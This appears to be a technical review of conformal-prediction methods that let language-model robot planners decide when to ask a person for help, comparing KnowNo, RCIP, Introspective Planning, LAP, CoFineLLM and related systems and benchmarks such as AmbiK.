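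An engineer could remove the assumption by scoring each calibration task over the whole tree. At every point that acceptable choices can lead to, they would record the planner's highest confidence in an acceptable option. The lowest of these numbers would be the task's confidence. The person could then choose any acceptable option, and the next set would still contain at least one. This would take more work, because with three blocks the engineer would have to score ten decision points instead of three. The robot would also ask more questions, because the cut-off would usually be lower.

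### Limiting the help rate as well as the errors

KnowNo's user chooses an error rate and has to accept the help rate that results. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) presents risk-calibrated interactive planning (RCIP), which lets the user limit both rates.

RCIP predicts which of a fixed list of intents the person has and works out the robot's best action for each. The robot keeps the actions that pass a cut-off and asks only if more than one remains. For example, a robot may be unsure whether a bin is for "vegetables" or "produce", but a carrot goes in the same bin either way, so the robot doesn't need to ask. This avoids some of the needless questions that KnowNo can ask when two options are equally good.

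RCIP has two settings, the cut-off and a "temperature" that sharpens or flattens the predictor's confidence scores. Lidard and colleagues test combinations from a grid of 2,000 cut-offs and five temperatures on 400 calibration scenes. They approve a combination only if its calibration results would be very unlikely had its true error rate been above the user's limit. If a combination fails in 40 of the 400 scenes, for instance, a true error rate of 15% is implausible, because it would produce 40 or fewer failures in less than 1% of calibration sets. Testing thousands of combinations would let some bad ones through by luck, so they test them in a fixed order and split the permitted 1% chance of a mistake among several starting points.

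The result is a list of approved combinations. With 99% confidence, all of them keep the error rate within the limit, so the user can choose any of them to set how independently the robot behaves. If the user also limits the help rate, a combination has to pass both tests. If the limits are too strict to meet together, the list is empty, which the user learns before deployment. KnowNo gives no such warning, because it can always meet a strict error target by asking for help more often. RCIP counts a request for help only when the set contains two or more actions. If the set is empty, the robot stops and the task counts as a failure.

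For plans of several steps, RCIP uses the same weakest-step score as KnowNo. The error limit stays the same, but the help limit rises. After a wrong action, the robot is in conditions that the calibration scenes don't represent, and it might ask for help in every task where this happens. Lidard and colleagues therefore add the error limit to the help limit. With limits of 15% for errors and 30% for help, the proof guarantees a help rate of at most 45%. To guarantee 30%, the engineer has to calibrate the help rate to 15%, and at this error limit no calibration can guarantee a help rate below 15%.

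The four test settings are only partly about instructions. In one simulation, a robot car and a human-driven car must pass through narrow hallways without knowing each other's choice. In another, a robot accompanies a person who is tidying a house. The other two settings use physical robots. A single arm sorts household objects into bins whose categories it has to infer, and a two-armed robot interprets an instruction about where to put an object. The table gives the share of tasks in which the robot had a correct plan and the share in which it asked a question.

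| Setting | Success without asking | RCIP | KnowNo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallways (simulated) | 59% | 86% success, 27% help | 87% success, 58% help |
| Accompanying a person (simulated) | 61% | 86% success, 0% help | 88% success, 58% help |
| Sorting into inferred categories | 58% | 76% success, 87% help | 75% success, 98% help |
| Two-armed sorting | 40% | 75% success, 85% help | 75% success, 93% help |

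Lidard and colleagues report a reduction in help of 5–30% in their introduction and 8–87% in their conclusion. The lower range roughly fits the table without its second row. That row is hard to accept because it shows 86% success with no questions. A robot that never asks can only act on its top choice, and the predictor's top choice was right in 61% of tasks. Changing the temperature can alter the top choice only when several intents lead to the same action. The reductions on physical robots, 11 and 8 percentage points, are more believable but modest, and the robot still asked for help in more than four tasks out of five.

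### Teams of robots and routes through buildings

Other researchers have applied the weakest-step score to longer or more complicated sequences. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) introduces S-ATLAS, a planner for teams of robots that share one mission. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) applies the score to a robot that follows directions through a building, such as "enter the second door". *CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a robot that searches an unfamiliar home for a named object, such as a chair.

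| System | Score for each calibration case | What the proof bounds | Assumptions besides similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-ATLAS | Lowest confidence in a right action, over all robots and time steps | Share of missions with a correct plan | Robots execute the plan without error and people answer correctly |
| ENCP | Worst adjusted score of a right move anywhere on the route | Share of routes on which every set contains the right move | None, but the proof doesn't bound how often the robot arrives |
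| CPNav | Lowest score on the best successful path | Share of searches that reach the object | A path exists, the robot moves reliably, backtracks fully and has enough steps |

In S-ATLAS the robots choose in turn, and each robot's language model receives the decisions the others have already made. A mission with three robots and ten time steps is therefore one sequence of 30 decisions. If each robot has 20 possible actions, the planner scores 60 options per time step, whereas a planner choosing for the whole team at once would have to score 8,000 combinations. Each robot also has its own prediction set, so the person knows which one needs help. However, the cut-off must be low enough for the lowest-scoring of the 30 decisions.

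Before a robot in S-ATLAS asks a person, it can ask its teammates to choose again in a different order, up to a limit that the user sets. This sometimes removes the uncertainty, but it seems to weaken the proof. Wang and colleagues treat the final order as a random draw like those in calibration, but the robots keep drawing until every set has one option, and a confident wrong answer ends the search just as a confident right one does. Setting the limit to zero avoids the problem, because the robot then goes straight to the person.

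ENCP changes the score so that the robot keeps more options when it is unsure. It divides each option's nonconformity score by 2 minus the planner's highest confidence at that step. An option with a confidence of 0.04 gets an adjusted score of 0.91 when the top option has a confidence of 0.95, but only 0.60 when the top option has 0.40. The lower score makes the robot more likely to keep the option.

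Feliren and colleagues compared ENCP with pooling the steps from all routes and calibrating on them as if they were separate decisions. With one navigation model and a 10% error target, the sets from pooling included the right move at 85.4% of steps. ENCP's sets included it at 96.5% of steps, but held 6.7 moves on average, compared with 2.6 for pooling. Pooling may have fallen short partly because the test buildings were new to the model.

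In simulations with a person who always knows the right move, a robot that asked whenever its set held more than eight moves raised its success rate from 71.2% to 91.1%, with an ask rate of 32.3%. Asking whenever the set held more than one move raised success to 98.8%, with an ask rate of 68.7%. The route guarantee doesn't cover either result, because the calibration routes come from the model navigating alone, and a person's corrections take the robot to places it would not have gone. KnowNo avoids this problem by calibrating on correct histories. With the eight-move threshold, the robot also guesses when its set holds two to eight moves, so coverage no longer implies success.

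In CPNav, when no direction passes the cut-off, the robot turns back and tries one it skipped earlier instead of asking a person. In calibration, the robot keeps exploring each home after finding the object, looking for the successful path whose weakest step has the highest score, so that the cut-off isn't based on an unnecessarily doubtful route.

The cut-off is still very low. In the main simulation, with a 30% error target and 500 calibration searches, a direction needed a score of only 0.06 to pass. Chen and colleagues report that the robot found the object in 86% of searches, compared with 81% for the same system without calibration. The proof guarantees only 70%, which is less than the robot achieved without it. The calibrated robot also walked 29.2 metres on average, while two competing systems with slightly lower success rates walked about 18. A person who could tell the robot that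 the chairs are in the other room would save it much of that distance.

### When conditions change

All of these bounds require new tasks to come from the same source as the calibration tasks. Feliren and colleagues found that the share of fully covered routes averaged within 0.2 percentage points of the target when calibration and test routes came from one pool. When the test routes ran through unfamiliar buildings, the share fell below the target in five of six combinations of model and dataset.

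Wang and colleagues point to robust conformal prediction as one way to prepare for change. It gives a bound for every mix of tasks within a chosen statistical distance of the calibration mix, but it makes the robot's prediction sets larger. Someone also has to choose the distance, and it's hard to see how the owner of a kitchen robot would know how far their requests are from those of another household.

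Online conformal prediction instead adjusts the cut-off during use. The basic rule updates q, the highest nonconformity score that passes, after each decision:

new q = q + γ × (miss − ε).

Here "miss" is 1 if the prediction set leaves out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, a miss raises q by 0.09, so that more options pass, and a hit lowers it by 0.01. The increases and decreases balance when one decision in ten is a miss.

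A household robot often doesn't learn whether it was right. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) leave q unchanged when no feedback arrives. When feedback does arrive, they divide the adjustment by p, the probability of receiving it. If the person responds a fifth of the time, a reported miss raises q by 0.45 and a reported hit lowers it by 0.05. On average, q moves as much as it would with constant feedback.

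Zhao and colleagues prove that the miss rate approaches ε in the long run, whatever the order or source of the tasks. The person can change their habits suddenly or let them drift. With a constant step size and constant p, their bound on the gap after T decisions simplifies to

gap between miss rate and ε ≤ (B/γ + 1/p) / T,

where B is the largest possible nonconformity score. With B = 1 and the numbers above, this is 15/T. After 100 decisions the robot may have missed up to 25% of the time, and after 1,000 up to 11.5%.

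This guarantee is weaker than the fixed one. KnowNo's bound applies to the next task, whereas the online bound applies to an average over time. The robot can therefore make all its early mistakes in a row, for example just after the person changes their mind, and still satisfy the online bound. The proof also averages over whether feedback arrives. If by chance none does, q never changes and the robot can miss every time.

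The bound also applies to individual decisions. An engineer could apply the rule to whole plans by updating once per task, but a robot that does five tasks a day would then need 200 days to reach 1,000 updates. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually work for limited periods, and their system resets its thresholds at the start of every episode. In their simulations, an episode is two attempts at the task, each of at most 100 steps.

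Their experiments do show the robot reacting to change. In a simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to the place a person wanted, then the person chose a new place. The share of steps with the person's input rose from about 20% to about 60%, while it stayed near 30% for a comparison method that measures disagreement among several models. The miss rate peaked at 40%, against 100% for the comparison method. When the preferred place instead shifted three times by smaller amounts, the robot asked more than the comparison method only at the second shift. These robots learned movements from demonstrations, so the results don't show how the rule would work with a language planner's options.

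Feedback at home would also be less regular. The proof assumes that, in a given situation, the chance of feedback doesn't depend on whether the robot was wrong. Zhao and colleagues fixed the rate of unprompted feedback at 20%, and on a physical robot their interface prompted the person at random to maintain it. Someone in a kitchen is more likely to speak up when the robot reaches for the metal bowl than when it takes the plastic one. The robot would then get feedback on a larger share of its mistakes than of its correct choices, and would drift towards asking too often. If nobody is there to see a mistake, the cut-off doesn't change.

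## Tests of planners on written scenes

The proofs limit how often a planner fails, but they don't show how many questions the robot will ask to stay within that limit. The easiest way to find out is to test the planner without a robot. A program writes a scene with the objects on a counter, an instruction and a hidden record of what the person wants. The planner receives the objects and the instruction and returns its prediction set. The program counts a success if the set contains the wanted step, and a request for help if the set has more than one option.

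Every planner gets the same scenes and the same simulated person, so researchers can compare planners fairly and run hundreds of scenes with little effort. But these tests don't show how real people would answer, because the simulated person always picks the right option and never tires of questions. The list of objects is also always correct, and the robot never drops anything.

### KnowNo on a simulated tabletop

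In 2023, Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a simulated table with three blocks and three bowls, using Google's language model PaLM-2L as the planner. A program picked a clear goal, such as "put two blocks in the blue bowl", and replaced part of it with looser words. The simulated arm always picked up and placed the objects successfully, so the results depend only on what the planner chose. For each kind of loose wording, Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 400 scenes with ε = 0.15 and then ran 200 trials.

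| What the wording left unclear | Example | Help rate | Average set size | Help rate with whole-sentence scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object names | "receptacle" for a bowl | 18% | 1.18 | 32% |
| Positions | "next to the green bowl" | 69% | 2.23 | 82% |
| Quantities | "a few blocks" | 79% | 2.17 | 100% |

Much of the difference between the rows comes from the instructions. A planner can work out that a receptacle is a bowl, but no planner can work out whether "a few" means two blocks or three. If the two meanings were equally likely in every instruction about quantities, an unaided guess would fail half the time. To keep failures within 15%, the robot could guess in at most 30% of scenes and would have to ask in at least 70%. The Beta correction, which lowers the working error level to about 0.11, raises that minimum to about 78%. KnowNo asked in 79% of scenes, so a better planner could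 hardly have asked less often.

Poor scores can still produce large sets. With whole-sentence probabilities, the average set for quantities held 4.06 of the five options, so the person would have had to go through nearly the whole list to find the answer.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with five simpler rules. Simple Set adds up the letter probabilities until their sum passes a threshold. Ensemble Set does the same with how often the model gives each answer across 20 differently worded prompts. In Prompt Set the model lists the plausible options itself, and in Binary it labels its own choice "Certain" or "Uncertain". The last rule never asks. KnowNo came closest overall to the target of 85% success. The other rules missed the target by more as the instructions became more ambiguous, and Prompt Set succeeded in only 35% of the scenes about positions.

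The paper also compares help rates at equal success rates by varying the target. KnowNo's largest reduction in help relative to Simple Set was 24%, at certain success levels in the more ambiguous settings. This is the top of the 10–24% range reported across the paper's experiments. Binary did well at some success levels, but it has no setting for choosing the success level.

The set-up also favoured the planner because the examples in its prompt matched the kind of ambiguity being tested, as Mullen and Manocha (2024) learned from the KnowNo team and report in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language Model Planners*. For instance, the prompt for vague quantities contained examples of vague quantities. A robot in a home is not told which kind of ambiguity to expect. When Mullen and Manocha repeated the test, they used one prompt for all three kinds.

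### Adding reasoned examples

The planner in KnowNo answers with a letter straight after reading the options. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, have it reason first, with help from a store of worked examples:

1. People mark the valid options in 400 scenes. For "Put that drink in the top drawer", with an orange soda and a Pepsi on the counter, they mark both drinks.
2. A language model sees the marked options and writes a short explanation of why they are valid. Here it notes that "that drink" could be either one.
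3. A program files each explanation under a numerical summary of its instruction, so that instructions with similar meanings sit close together.
4. When a new instruction arrives, the program retrieves the three closest examples and adds them to the planner's prompt. The planner writes its options and an explanation in the same manner.
5. The planner then either lists the valid options directly or answers with one letter. In the second version, the letter probabilities go through the same conformal calibration as in KnowNo.

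Two rival methods also retrieve explanations, but their model writes them without seeing the right answers, and Liang and colleagues found that these explanations were often misleading. A store of about 100 examples was enough in ordinary kitchen scenes, and more than 200 brought little further gain. The longer prompts raised the cost of a GPT-4 test from $4.80 to $9.80.

Liang and colleagues also argue that success and help rates leave out too much. If someone asks for a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, the set contains the right answer and the robot asks, yet the question is a bad one. They add several measures, of which three matter most here:

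- The over-asking rate is the share of clear instructions on which the robot asks anyway.
- The overstepping rate is the share of the robot's unaided decisions that are wrong.
- The exact set rate is the share of scenes in which the set contains all the valid options and nothing else.

The over-asking rate depends on which instructions the researchers regard as clear. Liang and colleagues count "place the bowl in the microwave" as clear when one bowl is plastic and the other metal, because only the plastic one is safe. Asking which bowl to use is therefore an error in this test, although it is KnowNo's best-known example of a good question and many owners would probably not mind being asked.

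The main test used GPT-4 Turbo as the planner in 200 kitchen scenes, some with safety hazards. The calibrated methods had a target success rate of 85%. The last column, which isn't in the paper, is the share of scenes in which the robot didn't ask multiplied by the overstepping rate.

| Method | Success | Help | Over-asking | Overstepping | Exact sets | Wrong unaided actions, share of all scenes |
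|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% | about 8% |
| Prompt Set | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% | 73.5% | about 13% |
| Retrieval without marked answers | 88.0% | 65.0% | 2.6% | 26.1% | 81.5% | about 9% |
| Introspective Planning, calibrated | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% | about 8% |
| Introspective Planning, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 93.0% | about 1% |

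### Wrong actions taken without asking

KnowNo almost met its target in this test, but its behaviour looks poor. It asked for help with about half of the clear instructions, and when it acted alone, it was wrong more than a third of the time.

These figures are compatible because KnowNo rarely acted alone. It did so in 22.5% of scenes and was wrong in 35.3% of those, or about 8% of all scenes. The 8% may be slightly too high, because the help rate leaves out empty sets, in which the robot has nothing to carry out. KnowNo failed in 15.5% of all scenes, so in roughly half of its failures the robot would have done the wrong thing. In most of the others, the person would have seen a list without the right option and stopped the robot.

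KnowNo's guarantee of 85% success covers all scenes together, including those where the robot asks for help. Most of its successes came from asking, and when the robot acted without asking, it was right about 65% of the time.

The calibrated version of Introspective Planning looks much better on overstepping, at 21.6%. But it acted alone in 37% of scenes, and 21.6% of 37% is again about 8%. The wrong actions were as common as before, and the rate fell because the robot took more right ones. Liang and colleagues ran the same comparison with GPT-3.5 and on kitchen scenes without the added hazards, and the arithmetic comes out much the same in three cases out of four:

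| Planner and scenes | Help rate: KnowNo | Help rate: Introspective Planning, calibrated | Wrong unaided actions: KnowNo | Wrong unaided actions: Introspective Planning, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ordinary kitchen | 72.0% | 60.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4, with hazards | 77.5% | 63.0% | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5, ordinary kitchen | 74.5% | 59.5% | 15.0% | 14.8% |
| GPT-3.5, with hazards | 94.0% | 71.5% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

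In the last row, the better method produced more wrong actions. KnowNo with GPT-3.5 asked for help with nearly everything, so it had few chances to act wrongly. Examples with reasoning made the planner more confident, so it acted alone more often, and wrong actions made up more of its permitted failures.

Because the user fixes the failure rate, ε, better scores reduce the number of questions, not the number of failures. A user who cares more about wrong actions than about questions can choose a lower ε. With the better scores, the robot might then ask about as often as KnowNo did and make fewer mistakes. Liang and colleagues found that their method oversteps less as the target success rate rises.

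KnowNo's success rate was 83.0% or 84.5% in all four tests, slightly below the 85% target. A test of 200 scenes can easily be off by two or three points. But with 400 calibration scenes and the Beta correction, average coverage should be about 89%, so four results below 85% are a little surprising. The correction may have been weaker than the one Ren and colleagues describe, or the test scenes may have been somewhat harder than the calibration scenes.

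### Direct answers without a guarantee

The method without conformal calibration, in which the planner listed the valid options after its explanation, had the best results in the table. Its success rate was 96.5%, and it never asked about a clear instruction. Its help rate was 67.5%, 10 percentage points below KnowNo's.

Part of the gap between the direct and calibrated versions comes from the success target. Calibrating for 85% success means accepting 15% failures, so the calibrated method's 87.5% is in line with its target. A higher target would raise success, but the robot would also ask more questions. The gap in exact sets, 93% against 58%, is harder to attribute to the target.

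A more likely cause is that the calibrated version has to answer with a single letter. Suppose the model's explanation lists options A and C as valid. The direct version outputs both, and the robot asks for help. In the calibrated version, the probabilities of the five letters must add up to 1. If the model assigns 0.88 to A and 0.08 to C, a cut-off of 0.15 keeps only A, and the robot acts on a guess even though the explanation included C. Liang and colleagues note this limitation, which arises because the method treats the options as mutually exclusive.

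One attempted fix was to calibrate over whole sets of options. The planner judges whether each possible combination contains exactly the valid options. Five options allow 31 combinations, and the method keeps every combination that passes the cut-off. The robot acts alone only if a single combination remains and it contains one option. This version asked for help too often, and the single-letter version performed better.

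A direct planner has no ε, so the user cannot choose its failure rate in advance, but anyone can test the finished planner and estimate an upper limit on that rate. The direct version failed in 7 of 200 scenes. A standard binomial calculation gives 99% confidence that its failure rate is below about 8%, provided that the test scenes are random draws from the mix the robot will meet and that nobody used them to adjust the prompts. Conformal prediction needs much the same conditions, but it lets the user choose the rate and get a new cut-off without rewriting anything. If a direct planner fails too often, an engineer has to revise it.

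### Test scenes unlike the calibration scenes

Both kinds of assurance weaken when the scenes change. Liang and colleagues tested this with three further collections based on the ordinary kitchen scenes. One contains only clear instructions, one contains only ambiguous ones and one has new objects and instructions. A fourth collection, based on the scenes with hazards, contains only safety-critical cases. With GPT-4 as the planner, the results were:

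| Test scenes | KnowNo: success | KnowNo: help | Introspective Planning, direct: success | Introspective Planning, direct: help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only clear instructions | 95.0% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 1.0% |
| Only ambiguous instructions | 93.5% | 85.5% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| New objects and instructions | 85.0% | 61.0% | 92.0% | 65.0% |
| Only safety-critical | 83.0% | 78.0% | 93.0% | 72.0% |

KnowNo performed well here, but the first two rows are a weak test. If the first two collections differed from the mixed kitchen scenes only in their share of ambiguous instructions, its success rate on the mixed scenes should have been between 93.5% and 95.0%. It was 83.0%, so the scenes in the first two collections must have been easier in other ways.

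The tests with new objects are more informative. KnowNo reached exactly 85% with GPT-4 and 80% with GPT-3.5, though with only 100 scenes a shortfall of five points could be chance. With GPT-4, the direct version of Introspective Planning dropped from 99.5% on the mixed kitchen scenes to 92% on the new ones. That is still a good result, but its failure rate rose from one in 200 to about one in 12, which an owner relying on the first figure would not have expected.

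On the safety-critical scenes, KnowNo's sets included at least one unsafe option 64% of the time, against 6% for the direct version. Its success rate doesn't reflect this, because a robot that asks "the plastic bowl or the metal one?" still succeeds in this test if the imaginary person knows not to put metal in a microwave. The planners that relied on prompting alone did far worse than either, succeeding in 45% to 55% of these scenes. They asked for help in 29% to 43%, so they often went ahead with the wrong step.

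These comparisons leave out the calibrated version of Introspective Planning, the one whose guarantee depends on the scenes staying the same. They therefore don't show how much of its reduction in questions would remain in a new kitchen.

### Scores that account for what is possible

Introspective Planning reduces questions by improving the planner's confidence scores, and other researchers have tried other ways to do this. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, for example, a vision-language model with better-calibrated scores asked for help less often, while its prediction sets still covered the right answer.

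Mullen and Manocha's method, LAP, corrects each score for whether the step can be done at all. It multiplies the letter probability by a feasibility score between 0 and 1:

corrected score = letter probability × feasibility.

Ahn and colleagues had used a similar product to choose a robot's next skill, but they trained a model to estimate the chance of success. LAP needs no training. Mullen and Manocha describe three ways to get the feasibility score:

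- **From the object list.** The score is 1 if every object in the step is on the list of things in the scene, and 0 otherwise. This removes steps with invented objects, such as "pick up the coffee cup" on a counter without one.
- **From the camera.** An image-recognition model estimates how likely it is that each object in the step is present, and the program averages the estimates.
- **From a second prompt.** The language model answers whether the step is "possible and safe", and the program reads off the probability of "True".

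Suppose the planner scores the plastic bowl 0.44 and the metal bowl 0.41, and the cut-off is 0.21. Both bowls pass, so the robot asks which one to use. If the second prompt then gives the plastic bowl a feasibility of 0.95 and the metal bowl 0.1, multiplying each score by its feasibility gives corrected scores of about 0.42 and 0.04. Only the plastic bowl passes, so the robot heats the food without asking.

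In the simulated tabletop test, with GPT-4 as the planner, the version of LAP based on the object list worked best. At a success rate of 60%, its help rate was 8.9%, compared with 30.1% for KnowNo. This is a large reduction, but few people would accept a robot that fails in two out of five scenes. LAP was also better at almost all other success rates. Mullen and Manocha report that the area under the curve of success against help was 0.780 for LAP and 0.699 for KnowNo. Binary came close to LAP at 77% success.

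The savings also come without a guarantee. Mullen and Manocha didn't calibrate a cut-off. They tried values from 0.0000001 to 0.7 on the test scenes and plotted the results, so the curves show what each method could achieve if someone already knew the right cut-off. An engineer could calibrate LAP's scores, because the conformal proof accepts any score fixed in advance. But if the object list misses the bowl the person wants, the right step scores 0 however confident the planner was. If that happened in more than a fraction ε of calibration scenes, the cut-off would fall to 0 and the robot would ask every time.

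*LBAP*, the 2025 revision of the paper, describes the correction as Bayesian inference that combines the planner's initial confidence with evidence from the scene and general knowledge.

### Training a model for small sets

An engineer can also change the planner itself, though early attempts went badly. Ren and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 on their scenes, but it always overfitted to the examples, even when there were thousands. When Mullen and Manocha trained GPT-3.5 to write the options, it needed 14% more help on average, mostly because of kinds of ambiguity they had kept out of the training data.

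*CoFineLLM* (2025) had more success in a narrower setting. Its planner is Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, which steers an agent around a grid of 36 squares with coloured keys, balls and boxes. At each step it chooses among six actions, such as "turn left" or "pick up". Ordinary training rewards the model for giving the right action a high probability. CoFineLLM adds a penalty that anticipates the calibration to come:

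penalty = highest confidence in a wrong action − cut-off, if this is positive and the right action passes; otherwise 0.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.20 and the right action has a confidence of 0.60. If the strongest wrong action has 0.30, it also passes, so the robot would have to ask, and the penalty is 0.10. If it has 0.15, there is no penalty. There is also no penalty if the right action fails to pass, because shrinking the sets of passing actions makes sense only after the model has learned what is right. The program recalculates the cut-off every ten rounds because it depends on the model's scores, which change during training.

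An earlier penalty, designed for image classifiers, lacks this safeguard and the ordinary training term. It did not improve Gemma, which initially gave high confidence to wrong actions. The agent asked for help at every step both before and after training.

| Target success | Help rate, ordinary training | Help rate, CoFineLLM | Missions without any question, ordinary training | Missions without any question, CoFineLLM |
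|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

The help rate here is the share of steps on which the planner asks for help. At the 95% target, ordinary training lowered this rate from 100% to 12.7%, and the special penalty lowered it by another three percentage points. The penalty's benefit almost disappeared at a 96% target, even though that is only slightly stricter than the 95% used in training. In 80 missions on a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, the penalty reduced the help rate from 11.7% to 6.0%, and success stayed above 95%.

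Success rates were well above the targets. With a target of 85%, CoFineLLM completed 97% of missions. This is probably because several routes lead to the same ball, so an agent that leaves the recorded route can still reach it. If so, the calibration makes the agent ask for more help than it needs.

The instructions in this test, such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key", are mostly clear. The planner asks for help because it is unsure which way to turn, so its help rates can't be compared with KnowNo's, where only the person knows the answer. Training can teach a model to find the yellow ball but not which of two identical balls a person means, and a penalty on large prediction sets might encourage it to pick one.

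### When the planner's probabilities aren't available

KnowNo, LAP and the calibrated version of Introspective Planning need letter probabilities. Derner notes that current proprietary models often don't provide them. Researchers have two main substitutes.

One way to score the options is to ask the model repeatedly and count its answers, as Ensemble Set does. In the tabletop test, this method reached high success with little help when the target was loose, but it needed 20 times as much computation as KnowNo. Its success also reached a ceiling, because in some scenes all 20 runs missed the right option, which then scored 0. An option with a true probability of 5% gets no votes in 20 independent runs more than a third of the time. Calibration can't repair such a score, for the same reason as in LAP. If the right option gets no votes in more than a share ε of calibration scenes, the cut-off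 drops to 0, every option passes and the robot always asks. Ren and colleagues suggest combining repeated answers with conformal prediction as future work, which would need enough runs to keep zeros rare.

The other substitute is to ask the model which options are plausible or how sure it is. This was the weakest approach in the 2023 tabletop test. GPT-4 did much better in the kitchen scenes, with 82.5% success for Prompt Set and 96.5% with reasoned examples. Stronger models and better examples seem to have made self-reports far more useful, though the safety-critical scenes show that they can fail badly without such examples. An engineer could let the user set the error rate by having the model grade each option from 0 to 100 and calibrating the grades. But if the model gives most options the same few round numbers, many will tie at the cut-off and pass together, so the robot will ask more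 questions.

Newer models can also fail to follow the multiple-choice format. When Mullen and Manocha used GPT-4 Turbo to write the options, it often asked for clarification instead. That may be sensible in a conversation, but it left the program with no options to score, which limited the success rate.

Some methods need even more access. *Towards Reliable LLM-Based Robots Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* trains small networks on the language model's internal features to estimate how clear and how familiar a task is. Only the company that runs a model, or someone who has downloaded its weights, can read those features. CoFineLLM's training needs the same access, which is one reason to use a small, open model like Gemma3-1B. But before training, Gemma3-1B asked for help at every step, so an engineer who needs to read a model's scores may have to start with a much weaker planner.

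## How closely test instructions resemble what people say

How often a planner asks for help depends on the instructions it gets, and in the tests so far, researchers have written those instructions or generated them with programs. For KnowNo, Ren and colleagues started with what an imaginary person wanted, then made the wording less precise. This gives every scene a known right answer, which calibration requires, but the wording may be nothing like what a person would say.

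### Instructions made from a template

For the simulated tabletop, a program built each goal from a template with a verb, a number or colour, an object, a position and a second object. It then swapped part of the goal for a looser expression:

- For names, a block became a "cube" or a "square object", a bowl became a "receptacle", and green became "grass-colored".
- For quantities, "a few", "a couple of", "some" and "a handful of" each stood for either two or three.
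- For positions, "near" and "beside" stood for any of four sides, "lateral to" for left or right, and "along the line of sight" for in front or behind.

Some program-generated instructions are odd, such as "Put the blue object at the right side of the grass-colored square object", an example in one planner's prompt that nobody is likely to say to a robot. The phrase "a couple of" causes a different problem. Most English speakers use it to mean two, and a planner that reads it that way fails whenever the program has picked three.

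The kitchen instructions are closer to ordinary speech. Ren and colleagues listed 18 objects, put three on the counter in each scene and drew the instruction evenly from seven kinds. GPT-4 wrote the indirect instructions. The last column of the table is a judgement about what a careful robot would do, not part of their data.

| Kind of instruction | Example | Does the robot need to ask? |
|---|---|---|
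| Clear | "Bring me a Coke" | No |
| Indirect, one answer | "I want a healthy fruit to munch on", meaning the apple | No |
| Several acceptable answers | "Bring me a cola", with a Coke and a Pepsi | No, either will do |
| Indirect, several acceptable answers | "Bring me something with a kick", meaning jalapeno chips or a RedBull | No, either will do |
| Unspecified place | "Put the Coke in the drawer", with two drawers | Yes |
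| Potentially unsafe | "Place the bowl on the stove, please" | Sometimes |
| Unclear pronoun | A sponge and some chips: "I don't want to use it for cleaning any more" | No, common sense settles it |

By this count, 14% to 29% of the scenes need a question. KnowNo's robot asked a question in 67% of them, so more than half of its questions were about something a careful robot could have worked out.

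### Why the mixture matters

Ren and colleagues chose equal shares for the seven kinds as part of the design, not because people make these requests equally often. But KnowNo's bound on failures is an average over exactly that mixture. If the cut-off stays the same, the failure rate in a particular household is

failure rate = sum over all kinds of (share of requests of that kind × miss rate for that kind).

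Suppose the prediction set misses the right step in 5% of scenes for five of the kinds and in 40% for the other two. If all seven kinds are equally common, the average is 15%, so the robot meets its target. In a household where the two hard kinds make up half of all requests, it fails 22.5% of the time. Where they make up only 5%, it fails less than 7% of the time, but it asks more questions than the target requires. These miss rates are invented, but they are consistent with the proof.

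The goals have the same limitation. For the instruction "Put the Coke in the drawer", the imaginary person wants each drawer half the time, so no planner can guess well. Most real people would probably put the Coke in the same drawer every time. If someone wants the top drawer nine times out of ten, a robot that always picks it fails 10% of the time and meets a 15% error target without asking.

### *AmbiK*'s paired kitchen tasks

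*AmbiK* offers a larger and more varied test, with 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks in English. The two tasks in a pair share a scene and differ in one detail, which only the clear version specifies. The researchers built the pairs in four steps:

1. They listed more than 750 foods and kitchen items by hand, in groups of similar things such as types of yogurt. For each scene they drew a few groups at random, with at least three items from each, and added seven fixtures such as a fridge and a sink. The average scene has 22.8 objects, compared with KnowNo's three on the counter.
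2. Mistral, a language model, wrote a clear task for each scene. The researchers kept the best 1,000.
3. ChatGPT reworded each task in three ways, one for each type of ambiguity, and wrote a clarifying question with its answer.
4. Three members of the team chose one rewording for each task, corrected it and made sure that it left only one thing open. They agreed with one another more than 95% of the time.

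| Type | Share of pairs | Clear version | Ambiguous version | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 42% | Put the vegetables in a large mixing bowl | Put them in a mixing bowl (there is also a small one) | Ask |
| Common sense | 42.5% | Crack two chicken eggs into the blender | Crack two eggs (there are also goose eggs) | Act |
| Safety | 15.5% | Boil water in the tea kettle | Heat up some water (there is also a microwave) | Act |

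To sort the tasks, the annotators imagined getting the instruction from a stranger. If they would have had to ask a question, they labelled the task as preferences. The other two types, safety and common sense, aren't clearly separated, and the team put the tea task under safety in one place and under common sense in another. This doesn't affect the scores, because the robot should act without asking in both cases. A robot that checks whether it may use the microwave therefore loses marks, although the team write that obvious questions are less of a nuisance when they concern safety.

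A robot that followed these rules perfectly would ask in 21% of the 2,000 tasks. That figure also results from the design, because the team found safety tasks the hardest to produce and told annotators to choose the safety version whenever it sounded adequate, even if they preferred another. The language is also rather formal. Ambiguous tasks average 21 words, and many begin with "Kitchen Robot, please".

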